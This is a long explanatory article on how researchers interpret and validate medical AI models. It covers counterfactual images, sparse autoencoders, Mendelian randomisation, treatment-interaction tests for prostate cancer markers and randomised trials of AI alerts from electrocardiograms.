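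Other methods passed this test, but even an accurate heatmap that highlights a blood vessel cannot show whether the model is using the vessel's width, colour or curvature. Nor can a heatmap pinpoint a tint that covers the whole image. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* also warns of confirmation bias, which can lead researchers to overestimate a model. A pathologist who sees a tumour highlighted may assume that the model is using it for the right reason.

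### Generating a counterfactual image

A counterfactual image is a version of a patient's image that a program has altered so that the model's prediction changes. (The same can be done with a heartbeat.) Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, produced such images with a system called StylEx, which works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to make the prediction.
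2. Train an encoder, which compresses each image into a list of numbers, and a generator, which rebuilds the image from that list and the classifier's prediction.
3. During this training, penalise rebuilt images that look fake, differ from the original, or get a different response from the classifier. Without the last penalty, the generator could drop faint details that the classifier needs.
4. Change one of the generator's internal settings at a time, rebuild the image and record how far the classifier's prediction moves.
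5. Keep the settings that most often move the prediction by more than 0.15. Discard any that raise it for some images and lower it for others.
6. Show experts the same image with each remaining setting turned up and down.

Lang and colleagues applied this method to eight predictions from photographs of the retina, photographs of the front of the eye, and chest X-rays. Engineers, social scientists and medical specialists then discussed what each setting changed and why it might matter. The table gives some of their conclusions.

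| Prediction | Change that affected it | Panel's view |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes running towards the centre of the lens | Known sign |
| Smoking | Wider veins in the retina | Known sign |
| High blood pressure | Narrower small arteries in the retina | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Fainter vessels on the white of the eye | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Likely confounder |
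| High long-term blood sugar | Paler edge of the eyelid | Possibly new |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Larger left side of the heart | Known sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Different exposure | Likely confounder |

The known signs are reassuring, because they show that the method can find features doctors already trust. The eyeliner result is a good example of a confounder. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the setting that thickened the eyeliner also raised the classifier's estimate that the patient was female. Exposure may matter because it varies more in portable X-rays, and those often show sicker patients. (The paper contradicts itself on whether darker or lighter images looked more abnormal to the classifier.)

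The panel's explanations are hypotheses, and some look strained. For instance, a pale ring around the cornea becomes more common with age, as does high blood sugar, but the ring lowered the predicted chance of high blood sugar. The panel explained this by suggesting that the sickest older patients had already left the screening programme that supplied the photographs.

Something similar happened with race. The collarbone tends to sit higher in portable X-rays, and the panel expected Black patients to have more of these X-rays because they are admitted to hospital more often. But a higher collarbone lowered the predicted chance that the patient was Black. The panel then suggested that White patients made up a larger share of the portable X-rays in this data set. Either explanation may be right, but the panel found a way to explain both the result it expected and the opposite one, and it has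 not yet tested either explanation.

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their method was not designed to establish causes. Experts could see some changes but couldn't describe them, so the process stopped before those changes were named. The team wanted classifiers with an AUC of about 0.8 or more, but those for smoking and high blood sugar reached only 0.71 and 0.70, which left less signal to explain.

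The generator may also add something unnatural that the classifier then responds to. Newer systems use diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many small steps. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, experts could not tell generated photographs of the retina from real ones, but they could pick out generated cross-sectional scans more often than chance. Researchers therefore have to check realism for each kind of image.

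### Altering one feature without the generator

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that separate melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Some of these researchers had earlier exposed the shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray models.

The researchers generated two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. They compared these versions with each other rather than with the original, so that marks the generator leaves on every image wouldn't be mistaken for features the classifier uses. They also trained the generator not to change anything that didn't affect the prediction. Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of these images, without knowing which version was which, and described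 the differences in their own words.

The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. But they also noted differences in the skin around the lesion, including hair, brown spots, skin texture and a pink tint. These differences did not affect all the classifiers in the same way. DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma, one of the apps, rated them as more malignant.

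The tint was simple enough to test without a generator. DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of 20,260 images with a formula and reran the classifiers. The predictions moved in the directions the counterfactual images had suggested, by up to 0.17 on DeepDerm's 0-to-1 scale. Lighting or a camera's colour settings could cause a similar colour shift, so the result is strong evidence of an acquisition trace.

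They couldn't do the same for most of the other features, because no program could reliably add, say, an irregular network of pigment without changing anything else. The generator can also fail to separate one factor from another. The malignant versions often had darker surrounding skin, which could reflect a response to skin tone, lighting or both.

Blood vessels can be edited more precisely. *A General Bézier Tree Encoding Counterfactual Framework for Retinal-Vessel-Mediated Disease Analysis* (2026) describes a program that represents the retina's vessels as a tree of smooth curves and twists them further in graded steps. In three examples, the strongest twisting raised the predicted probability of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's vessels, from below 0.17 to above 0.93. Two networks of different designs responded more strongly as the twisting increased, which makes a stray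 artefact a less likely explanation than it would be for a single jump. But three examples are few, and the experiment shows only that the networks respond to twisted vessels, not that diabetes twists them.

### What would refute a named feature?

*From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers rarely try to prove their explanations wrong. It defines an explanation as a description in ordinary language that predicts what the model will do. A good explanation is open to criticism, is hard to change without losing its predictive power, and does not depend on its proposer's authority. "The model looks at the tumour" is a poor explanation by this standard because it would fit almost any result.

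Researchers tested an explanation of a model that estimates risk from slides of bowel cancer. According to the explanation, well-organised tissue and immune cells should lower the risk score, and tumour cells mixed with fat cells should raise it. They slid a small window across a slide so that each new position took in a little more of one of these features, and watched how the score changed.

Including healthy glands raised the score when it should have lowered it, and the researchers often saw very high scores for glands elsewhere. Including immune cells also raised the score in their example, although many other areas with immune cells had low scores. Only the claim about fat cells held up consistently.

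A sliding window has the advantage of using only real tissue, but each move also drops some tissue from the opposite edge, so a change in the score could come from that loss rather than from the tissue added. A single counterexample can't refute a claim about what usually happens, so the explanation should include how often its predictions should hold.

Schirris and colleagues therefore measured how well whole explanations predict the model's output. They had GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, describe 132 patches of tissue and then use an explanation to guess whether the risk model had scored each patch high or low. The detailed explanation had an AUC of 0.62, the same as a crude rule that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it. An irrelevant explanation about cows and camels had an AUC of 0.55. GPT-4o's mistakes in describing tissue may have hidden a difference between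 the detailed explanation and the crude rule.

Evidence against a claim such as "the network responds to twisted vessels" would be that straightening the vessels does not change the prediction, or that measured twisting does not correlate with the network's predictions on new images. If twisting were equally common in people with and without the disease, the network could still respond to it, but twisting would not be a biomarker.

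### Telling male from female retinas

Researchers have taken the retinal networks that predict sex through most of the five steps. The search for what these networks respond to began when Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) reported, in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, that a network trained on photographs from 284,335 patients predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in two test sets. Ophthalmologists who examined 100 heatmaps found that they mostly highlighted the optic disc. But the heatmaps came from smaller, less powerful networks, which may have used different features from the one that scored 0.97.

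The signal appears in more than one data set. Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021) obtained an AUC of 0.94 in Singapore in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*. Some of what networks learn may still be specific to their training data, since *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* notes that the accuracy of Korot and colleagues' model fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on outside data.

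Eye specialists proposed many explanations, from the shape of the vessels to traces of mascara. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, tested one based on X chromosomes. Most women have two, and each cell switches one of them off at random, which might leave a patchwork among the light-sensitive cells of the retina. People with Turner syndrome are female but have only one X chromosome, so they would have no patchwork. If the network relied on the patchwork, it should have classified these patients as male. It classified 33 of 36 as female, so the researchers rejected the idea.

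They then moved a grey square across 120 photographs and recorded where it changed the prediction. Covering the area around the optic disc changed it in 80% of them. The angle between certain vessels leaving the disc differed between the sexes, but the disc's size and its distance from the centre of the retina did not separate them well.

Telling people about the angle did not help them much. After a tutorial and 50 practice images with feedback, 210 people averaged 54% correct on an online quiz, compared with 82.9% for the network. Dieck and colleagues concluded that the network must also use other features.

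Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues had started instead with features that eye specialists already knew how to measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes their simple statistical model, which combined the colour around the disc, the shape of the disc and the positions of vessels, and had an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. This shows that male and female retinas differ in ways people can measure, but not that any network uses those differences.

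### From hypotheses to measurements

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, drew hypotheses from a network's output and then tested them separately. In 2023 they trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes to predict sex. Its AUC was 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. They made heatmaps and also used a program to alter photographs until the network's output shifted towards male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc.

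The researchers wrote down 14 specific hypotheses from these pictures, for example that men's vessels have more branches. One of their heatmap methods, Guided Grad-CAM, had failed Adebayo's test with random weights. That did little harm here, because a misleading heatmap could only suggest a bad hypothesis, which the measurements would reject.

They measured each feature in 100 new photographs, and nine of the 14 differed between men and women as predicted. They then measured those nine in another 400 photographs, and five again differed as predicted. The table gives the gap between the sexes in standard deviations for seven of the nine.

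| Measurement | First 100 images | Next 400 images | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of nodes in the vessel network | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Size of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
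| Darkness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

Every gap shrank. Only large gaps reach statistical significance in a small sample, and some are large partly by chance, so the first estimates were bound to be too high on average. If the researchers had stopped after 100 photographs, they would have reported a sex difference in optic disc size that they could not replicate.

The confirmed gaps are small. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations gives an AUC of only about 0.58. Two of the five results were also barely significant. The 500 photographs came from 367 patients, so some patients contributed more than one, but a standard *t*-test treats every photograph as independent. These two results might not remain significant in an analysis that accounts for repeated patients.

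### How much of the accuracy did the named features recover?

Delavari and colleagues also taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists in about 15 minutes. When shown one man's retina and one woman's, the ophthalmologists correctly picked the man's 51.6% of the time before the training, which is no better than guessing, and 65.9% of the time afterwards. Thirty-one people with no experience of retinal photographs did just as well.

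AUC also scores random pairs, so 65.9% on this task is comparable to an AUC of 0.66. The results so far compare as follows.

| Who or what made the prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues' network | AUC 0.97 |
| Yamashita and colleagues' measured features | AUC 0.78 |
| Delavari and colleagues' network | AUC 0.66 and 0.73 |
| Ophthalmologists after training | 65.9% of pairs |
| Dieck and colleagues' network | 82.9% of images |
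| People taught the vessel angle | 54% of images |

The patient groups differ, so the scores can be compared only roughly. The ophthalmologists scored close to the network that had inspired their training, and Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to use all the information the network used. But equal scores don't prove that two observers use the same features. The training also included 50 practice pairs with the right answers, and people could have picked up cues from them that nobody had named. A comparison group that saw the 50 pairs without the list of features would have shown how much the list contributed.

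The network was also weak, trained on about 540 times fewer images than Poplin and colleagues' network. The trained ophthalmologists achieved about a third of the improvement over chance that an AUC of 0.97 represents, and Yamashita and colleagues' features achieved about 60%. Nobody has identified what accounts for the rest, and *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, published in March 2026, still calls the features behind the best predictions elusive. The model may combine many tiny cues, or some of the signal may come from how staff took the photographs.

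Measured features sometimes classify images as well as a network does. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features*, classified eye diseases using only measurements of the vessels. On the public collection HRF, they matched RETFound, a large network trained on retinal photographs, with an accuracy of 91.1%. HRF has only 45 photographs, so the tie is weak evidence that the methods perform equally well. More usefully, they found signs that the large networks also respond to the photograph's scale and the retina's position within it, which vessel measurements can leave out.

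### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Generated images are of little use when the data are not pictures. Researchers can instead study the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that a layer of the network produces for each input. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a known property from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the representation contains information about that property. The classifier that identified hospitals from the features of the tissue-slide network UNI was a probe, but the disease prediction hardly depended on the hospital information it found.

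A variation tests whether the prediction depends on the property. In *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*, Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues (2021) applied it to networks that predict features of breast tumours, such as whether they have oestrogen receptors. They collected patches of tissue that showed a particular concept, such as low-grade cancer, along with random patches, and trained simple classifiers on the network's internal numbers to tell the two apart. This gave them a direction in the representation that stands for "low grade". They then calculated whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's prediction.

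Low grade was associated with predictions that the tumour had the receptors, which matches what pathologists know. But Dawood and colleagues later found that such models are less accurate among tumours of the same grade. So a feature that experts approve of can still be a proxy.

This method covers only concepts that someone has thought to test. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without a list. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each representation *h* as a sum of a few building blocks:

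*h* ≈ *b* + *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *f*<sub>n</sub>*d*<sub>n</sub>

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a feature's fixed direction in the representation, and each *f* is the strength of that feature in the current input. Training makes the sum as close to *h* as possible while forcing nearly all the *f* values to be zero. Because each input can use only a few features, a feature often represents one recognisable thing.

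Researchers can then estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction *p* by multiplying the feature's strength, *f*<sub>i</sub>, by the gradient, ∂*p*/∂*f*<sub>i</sub>, the rate at which the prediction changes as the feature gets stronger. They name a feature by looking at which inputs make it strong.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, applied these tools to a blood test. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, worked with Prima Mente. Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, reads DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood, along with the chemical tags, called methyl groups, that some fragments carry. Prima Mente had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease among 81 people in Oxford, about half of whom had the diagnosis. The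 patients and the healthy participants were similar in age and sex.

Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methyl groups, so the researchers expected those to matter most. Probes showed that the representation contained each fragment's methylation and length. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers then found that nine features accounted for most of the model's ability to detect the disease, and all nine tracked fragment length.

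Fragment length could plausibly carry biological information about disease. DNA in a cell is wound around protein spools, and a common fragment length, 167 units, matches the DNA around one spool plus a short connecting piece. Disease could change where the DNA breaks by altering how it is packed or how cells die.

Goodfire then tried to do without Pleiades. The researchers calculated seven simple measures of fragment length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate measurements for only 81 people, enough that some could match the diagnosis by luck. To guard against this, they selected measurements on each of 100 random resamples of the group and kept the 11 that were selected at least 90 times. They put these 11 into a logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted measurements, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. The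 table shows the results, and those for other kinds of measurement.

| Measurements used | AUC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The interval for fragment length runs from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect. Most of it also overlaps with the interval for methylation, so Goodfire's conclusion that length generalises better is a reasonable guess but not established. To narrow the interval to about 0.05 either side of 0.78, the researchers would need roughly 330 people, half of them with Alzheimer's.

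The evidence that Pleiades relies on length is better, but still indirect, because gradients only estimate how the prediction would change if a feature changed slightly. A stronger test would be to change the length of the input fragments without changing their methylation and see whether the prediction changes. The simple formula's success doesn't show whether Pleiades relies on length, because the researchers fitted the formula to the diagnoses rather than to Pleiades's predictions.

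Even if Pleiades relies on fragment length, Goodfire acknowledges that its method cannot show whether length reflects the disease or an artefact of how the samples were collected. Delayed blood processing is an obvious possible cause of such an artefact. If a tube of blood stands too long before a laboratory separates the plasma, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA. A clinic that processed patients' samples later than healthy volunteers' samples would therefore create a difference in fragment length unrelated to the disease.

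As a precaution against this, Goodfire ranked the regions within each person instead of using absolute values. If handling made every fragment longer by the same proportion, the ranks would stay the same. But DNA from burst white blood cells might not affect every region equally, so ranking may not remove the whole effect.

The researchers also tried their final classifier, apparently the one that combined all three kinds of measurement, on people with and without Parkinson's disease. The AUC was 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's rather than common to all diseases that destroy brain cells. The result would also count against a handling artefact, but only if the Parkinson's study had the same differences in how it handled patients' and volunteers' blood as the Alzheimer's study. If it handled everyone's blood alike,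 the classifier would fail there even if it relied on a handling artefact.

Goodfire says validation in larger groups is under way. The trade magazine GEN reports that Pleiades is in a live study at 15 UK sites, and that it detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with a success rate of 89%. That figure describes the full model and covers two diseases, so it doesn't validate the 11 length measurements. A much smaller experiment could address the handling problem. A laboratory could split each person's blood into two tubes, process one at once and the other several hours later, and check whether the 11 measurements are the same for both.

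## Showing that acting on the signal helps patients

Suppose the two-tube experiment showed that the length of DNA fragments reflects Alzheimer's disease rather than how long the blood had been standing. Doctors would then have a blood test for Alzheimer's, but no evidence yet that ordering it helps patients. The benefit depends on whether a treatment works in the people the test flags, and on whether doctors act differently when they see the result.

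People often merge three causal claims about a signal, although each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The disease changes the signal | Recordings of the same people before and after they fell ill, or a match with a separate measure of severity |
| Changing the biology changes the signal | Inherited differences between people, or a treatment that moves the signal |
| Treating flagged people helps them | A randomised trial |

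A model's accuracy doesn't establish any of them. Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu (2025), in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare*, explain why with notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(*Y* | *X*) is the probability of an outcome among people with *X*, and ordinary machine learning estimates it well. P(*Y* | do(*X*)) is the probability of that outcome if someone made *X* happen, and observational data can't provide it without extra causal assumptions. Caruana's pneumonia model learned P(death | asthma), which intensive care had kept low, but a doctor deciding whom to send home needed P(death | do(send home)).

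The claim that the disease changes the signal is usually the easiest to support. For example, researchers could compare heart traces from the same people before and after a heart attack. Sex and genes can't explain a change within one person, but new medication can, so it would help to include people who take the same drugs for another reason.

### Inherited variants as a natural experiment

Researchers cannot randomly assign people a thicker heart muscle, but inheritance does something similar, because each child gets a random half of each parent's genes long before any hospital takes a scan. A genome-wide association study uses this by checking millions of genetic variants to see which are more common in people with a higher value of some trait, which can be the output of an AI model.

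In 2023 Sara Ahadi and colleagues used a network that estimates age from retinal photographs, and found several regions of the genome associated with the difference between the network's estimate and a person's real age. When they reduced the activity of a related gene in fruit flies, the flies' sight declined more slowly as they aged. Cameras don't affect people's DNA, so results like these are good evidence that at least part of a signal comes from the body.

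Mendelian randomisation goes a step further and uses the variants to estimate a causal effect. In its simplest form,

effect of trait on disease = (effect of variant on disease) / (effect of variant on trait)

If a variant raises the trait by 0.1 standard deviations and the log-odds of disease by 0.02, the trait's estimated effect is 0.2 log-odds per standard deviation, an odds ratio of about 1.22.

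In 2020 Hannah Meyer and colleagues studied the trabeculae, a network of muscular strands that lines the inside of the heart. They used software to measure how intricate the strands were on scans of 18,096 volunteers, and found 16 regions of the genome associated with the pattern. Mendelian randomisation then suggested that the shape of the strands affects the risk of heart disease.

The conclusion rests on three assumptions:

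- **The variants really do affect the trait.** This one is easy to check, and the 16 regions are evidence for it.
- **Nothing influences both the variants and the disease.** Ancestry could, because groups with different ancestry often differ in diet, income and medical care.
- **The variants affect the disease only through the trait.** Some of the 16 regions contain genes linked to blood flow and to the internal scaffolding of cells. Those genes might damage the heart by a route that has nothing to do with trabeculae.

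The last assumption is the hardest to defend for an imperceptible signal, because researchers who don't know which feature a network responds to cannot list the relevant genes' other effects. Ancestry is also a bigger problem than usual, because people of different ancestry may attend clinics with different scanners, and a trace of the scanner could then appear to be inherited. Comparing siblings avoids most of this problem, because chance determines which sibling inherits a variant.

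The direction of the analysis also matters. Researchers can test whether the disease changes the signal by checking whether genetic variants that raise disease risk also shift the signal. To test whether the biology behind the signal causes the disease, they start with variants that affect the signal, as Meyer and colleagues did with trabeculae. A diagnostic biomarker doesn't have to pass the second test.

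### Treatments that move the signal

A more direct approach is to treat people and see whether the signal changes. In 2022 Geoffrey Tison and colleagues tried this with two networks that detect hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that can obstruct blood leaving the heart. They ran both on 216 heart traces from 13 patients taking mavacamten, a drug that makes the muscle contract less forcefully. The scores fell by roughly half during treatment as the obstruction decreased.

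The agreement between two separately built networks is encouraging, but every patient took the drug, which might have altered the heart's electrical activity directly rather than by treating the disease. Regression to the mean could also contribute, since patients selected when their readings are unusually high tend to have lower readings next time, even without treatment. A placebo group would account for regression to the mean. To test for a direct drug effect, researchers could check whether surgery that relieves the obstruction moves the score in the same direction.

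Even a signal that responds to treatment can be a bad guide to whether the treatment helps. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with placebo in people whose extra heartbeats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. Of the 755 people on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

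### The interaction model

To find out whether a signal shows who will benefit from a treatment, researchers need outcomes for four groups: flagged and unflagged people, with and without the treatment. The usual model is

log-odds of the outcome = *a* + *bT* + *cS* + *dTS*

*T* is 1 for people who got the treatment and 0 for those who didn't, and *S* is 1 for people with the signal and 0 for those without it. So *a* is the log-odds for an untreated person without the signal, and *b* is the effect of the treatment in people without the signal. The prognostic part of the signal is *c*, which is how much the signal raises or lowers the risk of untreated people. The predictive part is *d*, called the interaction, which is how much the treatment's effect differs in people with the signal.

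Here is an invented example in which the outcome is death.

| | Risk untreated | Risk treated | Risk ratio | Deaths prevented per 100 treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20% | 14% | 0.70 | 6 |
| Others | 5% | 3.5% | 0.70 | 1.5 |

The treatment prevents 30% of deaths in both groups, so on the relative risk scale the signal is purely prognostic. But the treatment prevents four times as many deaths per 100 flagged people as per 100 unflagged people. Doctors would have to treat about 17 flagged people to prevent one death, compared with about 67 unflagged people.

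The answer even depends on which relative scale you use. Fitting the model to these figures gives *c* = 1.56 and *d* = −0.06. The interaction, *d*, isn't quite zero because equal risk ratios don't give equal odds ratios when the underlying risks differ. It disappears when you switch from odds to risks, so it isn't enough to call the signal predictive.

This qualifies the earlier point that a prognostic marker doesn't help a doctor choose between treatments. Suppose the treatment causes a fatal bleed in 3 of every 100 people, in addition to the deaths in the table. It would then prevent a net 3 deaths per 100 flagged people and cause a net 1.5 deaths per 100 unflagged people. Doctors could use a purely prognostic signal to decide whom to treat, provided the relative benefit is the same in both groups, which takes a trial to establish.

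*Stroma, Stress and Mitotic Control in Prostate Cancer* calls for an interaction test, specified in advance, to check whether the treatment effect differs between flagged patients and the others. It is a common mistake to conclude that a signal is predictive because the benefit is statistically significant in flagged patients but not in the others, who may have had too few deaths to show a benefit. If half the patients are flagged, each group's estimated treatment effect has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the two groups has four times the variance. Detecting an interaction therefore takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

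The treatment also has to be randomised. In routine care, doctors choose who gets a drug or an implanted defibrillator partly by how ill the patient looks. Statistical adjustment can correct only for the reasons they recorded.

### A prostate marker that passed the test

*Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* (Spratt, Tang and colleagues, 2023) ran this kind of test. Many men with prostate cancer have radiotherapy with several months of hormone therapy, which suppresses testosterone. Hormone therapy reduces the spread of the cancer, but it can cause hot flushes, loss of libido and thinning bones. Most men who have radiotherapy alone never develop distant metastases.

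The model combines images of biopsy slides with clinical data such as age and the blood marker PSA. Its developers trained the part that estimates benefit on data from 2,024 men in two trials, one in which everybody had hormone therapy and one in which nobody did. This is risky because any other difference between the trials could be mistaken for an effect of the therapy.

The validation was much better. The researchers fixed the model and its threshold, then gave them to independent statisticians, who applied them to 1,594 men from a different trial, RTOG 9408. That trial had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy, so differences between the training trials couldn't create a false interaction in the validation. The table shows the estimated 15-year risk of distant metastasis.

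| | Radiotherapy alone | With hormone therapy | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (543 men) | 14.4% | 4.0% | 10.5 |
| Others (1,051 men) | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.5 |

The interaction had a *p*-value of 0.01. Putting these risks into the formula above gives a *d* of about −1.3, far from −0.06, though the estimate is rough because it ignores men who died of something else first. The signal's prognostic meaning also depended on treatment. Flagged men developed metastases at nearly twice the rate of the others when treated with radiotherapy alone, but the rates did not clearly differ among men who also had hormone therapy.

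I would not read this as proof that unflagged men can skip the hormones.

The 95% interval for their benefit runs from 2.8 points of harm to 3.7 points of benefit, and some men would accept four months of side effects for the upper end of that range. The signal also did not predict who would live longer with hormones (*p* = 0.23 for the interaction). Spratt and colleagues argue that overall survival is a poor way to detect an effect on the cancer, because 78% of the deaths in the trial were not from prostate cancer. That's a fair explanation, but the effect on survival remains unproven.

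The researchers digitised all the slides on one model of scanner, so the trial can't show whether the marker works on slides scanned with other models. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer* similarly notes that studies that reuse old trials may not reflect how ordinary laboratories process and scan tissue.

Related markers have since passed similar tests. In *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Digital Pathology Biomarker*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a new model to predict which men would benefit from 28 months of hormone therapy instead of four. In a randomised trial of 1,192 men, the longer course lowered the 15-year risk of metastasis by 14 percentage points in men the model flagged and by none in the others (*p* = 0.04 for the interaction). They conclude that about a third of men with high-risk cancer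 could "safely be spared" the extra two years, but "safely" is too strong because the confidence interval for unflagged men includes a 39% reduction in the rate of metastasis.

Parker, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Prediction of Abiraterone Efficacy*, tested whether a model already known to be prognostic was also predictive. They used data from 1,137 men in two randomised trials of abiraterone, a drug that blocks testosterone production more completely than standard treatment. Among men the model flagged, 62% were alive without metastases after five years on standard treatment, compared with 81% with abiraterone. Among the others, the shares were 82% and 84%. Flagged men would have gained more even if the drug had the same relative effect in everyone, because their outcomes on standard treatment were worse. But the relative effect seen in the other men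 would have raised the flagged men's 62% only to about 67%. Most of the remaining gain reflects a larger relative effect in flagged men (interaction *p* = 0.02).

The effect on deaths is less clear. Prostate Cancer UK (2025) reported early results in which unflagged men's risk of death fell from 7% to 4% with abiraterone, too small a fall for the researchers to be confident that the drug had caused it. Press reports said the risk in flagged men fell from 17% to 9%. The relative reductions, 43% and 47%, are almost the same, as in the invented example. On these figures, the marker would still help a health service decide whom to treat first, but mainly because it identifies the men at highest risk.

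### Trials of alerts from heart traces

The prostate studies randomised who got the treatment, whereas trials of AI models that read ECGs usually randomise whether the doctor sees the model's output.

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao et al., 2021) reports the best-known early trial, EAGLE. Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, and a low value is treatable but often goes unnoticed. The researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams to receive the model's electrocardiogram results or continue usual care, and followed 22,641 adults with no known heart failure. Within 90 days, doctors had newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients in the AI group and 1.6% in the usual-care group.

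Among the 6% of patients whom the model flagged, 19.5% in the AI group and 14.5% in the other group were diagnosed with a low ejection fraction. More of the flagged patients in the AI group had an ultrasound scan of the heart (49.6% against 38.1%). If every diagnosis followed a scan, about 39% of the scanned patients in the AI group had a low ejection fraction, against 38% in the other group. So the alerts seem to have worked by getting more flagged people scanned. The alerts were also hard to ignore. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, doctors got an email suggesting a scan, and another if they neither ordered one nor gave a reason.

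*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial with 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan. New diagnoses were made in 1.5% of the AI group and 1.1% of the control group. Flagged patients in the AI group were scanned slightly less often than those in the control group (231 of 629 against 248 of 583), yet their scans found disease more often (34.2% against 20.2%). The reason is unclear, because an alert sent to every flagged patient's doctor doesn't obviously help the doctor choose which of them to scan. The alerts may have improved the choice indirectly, since flagged patients in the AI group saw a cardiologist more often. Staff who knew about the alert might also have read borderline scans as abnormal, although the increase was mainly in moderately low ejection fractions,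 not borderline ones. Deaths within 30 days did not differ between the groups.

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested an alert with death as the main outcome. Their model flagged hospital patients at high risk of dying, and they randomly assigned 15,965 patients to have their doctors warned or not. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% of the others had died (hazard ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

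Nearly all of the benefit was in patients with high-risk traces. The cardiologist Eric Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, puts it at 7 lives saved per 100 such patients, with a *p*-value of 0.026 for the interaction. These patients also received more intensive care. But cardiac deaths among them fell only from 2.4% to 0.2%, and that 2.2-point drop is about a third of the 7-point total. Most of the people the alert saved would apparently have died of noncardiac causes.

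The results since then are mixed. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 randomised trials. AI improved the main outcome in 22 of them, but that outcome was usually a measure such as a diagnosis or the time a procedure took. Only three trials used death, a new vascular event or the return of disease as the main outcome. One of these, published in 2026, tested AI support for treating stroke in 21,603 patients in China and found 26% fewer strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths over three months.

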